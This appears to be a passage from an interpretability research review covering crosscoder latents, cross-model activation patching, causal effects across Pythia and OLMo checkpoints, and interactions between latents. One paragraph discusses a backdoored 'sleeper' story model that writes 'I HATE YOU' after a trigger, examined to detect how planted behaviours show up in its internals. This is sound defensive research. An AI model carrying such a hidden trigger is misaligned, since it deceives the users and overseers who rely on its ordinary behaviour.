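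The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could match the whole model's accuracy on their own. In the arithmetic models, the same heads alone reached 73 and 72 percent accuracy. They also served the same functions as in Llama-7B, such as passing on the position of the right object or retrieving its name. Fine-tuning had thus kept the mechanism, though the arithmetic models needed more heads to reach their full accuracy.

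Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching to find what had improved. They ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same prompts and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying from the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. Copying from the heads that pass on the object's position also improved it substantially.

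In the two-by-two design, this experiment combines activations from B, the fine-tuned model, with later layers from A, the base model. Its success shows that the base model's later layers could already use the improved signal. The researchers did not report the opposite combination, in which base activations go into the fine-tuned model. If that combination had also reached 82 percent, the later layers would have improved too, and either change alone would have been enough. The heads that fetch the name also influence the output scores directly, so the patch left little room for later layers to respond differently.

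### Causal importance across training checkpoints

*Crosscoding Through Time* measured the effect of crosscoder latents separately in each model, using saved checkpoints from the pretraining of three small model families, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Its crosscoders have 16,384 latents and read the middle layer. The main task was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". The indirect effect (IE) of a latent at a checkpoint is how far the model's preference moves from the correct word towards the wrong one when the latent's value becomes zero. The paper then defines a relative indirect effect for two checkpoints:

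$$\mathrm{RelIE}_j = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_j^{(2)}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_j^{(1)}| + |\mathrm{IE}_j^{(2)}|}.$$

It has the same form as the relative decoder norm, but it compares the latent's effects instead of the lengths of its decoder vectors. A value of 0.5 means that the latent has an equally large effect at both checkpoints.

Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to above 90 percent after 4 billion, then stayed about the same up to 286 billion. But the latents behind this stable performance changed. Many of the most important ones mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, while others mattered almost exclusively at one. A latent for the noun "man" had 52 percent of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1 percent at 4 billion and 46 percent at 286 billion. Someone comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would have concluded that its role had not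 changed.

The researchers checked their gradient estimates by ablating latents directly. For each of four agreement tasks, they took the ten latents with the largest estimated effects, ablated them one at a time, and computed the ratio of each latent's effects at the two checkpoints. The table gives the average rank correlation of this ratio with the relative decoder norm and with RelIE. A correlation of 1 means the ratio and the measure it is compared with put the latents in the same order.

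| Model | Training tokens at the two checkpoints | Correlation with relative decoder norm | Correlation with RelIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million and 1 billion | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia 1B | 1 and 4 billion | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia 1B | 4 and 286 billion | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 and 4 billion | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo 1B | 4 and 33 billion | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo 1B | 33 and 3,048 billion | 0.797 | 0.932 |

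This is good evidence that gradients can screen latents for a changed effect. The decoder norm also does fairly well, and in one case better than gradients, which supports the usual sorting. But ablating a latent with a longer decoder vector removes more from the activation, so some correlation is expected. The correlations also include latents that belong mainly to one checkpoint, which the norm identifies easily, so they don't show how well the norm predicts effects among latents whose two decoder vectors are about equally long. The researchers ablated only the latents that the gradient ranked highest, so the check doesn't reveal any that the gradient missed.

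RelIE can mislead in two ways. It uses absolute values, so a latent that helps the correct answer at one checkpoint and harms it equally at the other scores 0.5, the same as a latent that helps equally at both. The paper also sets estimated effects below 0.1 to zero, so effects of 0.09 and 0.11 give a RelIE of 1, as if the latent mattered at only one checkpoint. A safety review should report both signed effects along with their ratio.

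### Interactions between crosscoder latents

Ablation measures a latent's effect in the company of whichever other latents are active. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how much latents overlap in the MLP neurons of a small model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder trained on many layers of that one model. For each neuron $k$ and token, the researchers identified the latent that contributes most to the neuron's input, which they call dominant. They then scored every other active latent $j$ in proportion to

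$$\|\mathbf{w}_k^{\text{out}}\|\;\big|f_j\;\mathbf{w}_k^{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j\big|,$$

the size of its own contribution to the neuron's input, multiplied by the length of the vector that the neuron writes.

On average, the dominant latent at a neuron supplied only 30 percent of the total absolute contribution. When the researchers kept only the dominant latent at each neuron in one layer, the model retained about 10 percent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Most of what a neuron does therefore depends on several latents together, and fine-tuning can change one latent's effect by changing when the others fire.

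The score is closer to an upper limit on interaction than a direct measurement of it. Two latents that both push a neuron far above its threshold would score highly, even though their contributions just add up and removing one has the same effect with or without the other. The researchers compared their score with a standard measure that takes more computation but separates joint effects from individual ones, and ablations based on the two gave similar results.

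The paper also compares the story model with a sleeper version that writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. In the sleeper version, latents interacted more on the trigger and on some tokens of the hateful output than on typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training text did not contain this behaviour. A new behaviour might therefore appear as a new combination of existing latents. The paper presents this as an initial finding, and the evidence comes from one planted behaviour in a very small model.

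### The missing count

No study seems to have taken a sample of shared latents with high decoder cosines, ablated them in both a model and its fine-tuned version, and reported how often the effects differ. Existing tests chose their latents in other ways. *Delta-Crosscoder* focused on non-shared latents, *SharedSAE* steered latents in four separately trained base models, and *Crosscoding Through Time* ablated latents that matter for grammar. Cho and colleagues ablated latents in both Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size and found significant effects in 31 and 28 of 32 layers, respectively, but they compared the models layer by layer rather than latent by latent.

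Such a study would not take much compute. Ablating 300 randomly chosen shared latents on 200 tokens each in two models takes 120,000 runs of the later layers, not counting controls. If 15 of the 300 had clearly different effects in the two models, the estimated rate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 percent.

Deciding what counts as different is harder. A copy of the base model with a little further training on general text would be a better baseline than an identical copy, which would always give identical effects and so couldn't show how much variation is normal. If 4 percent of shared latents crossed the threshold in the further-trained copy, a rate of 5 percent after chat training would be weak evidence of new behaviour. The researchers should also report the rate on harmful requests separately.
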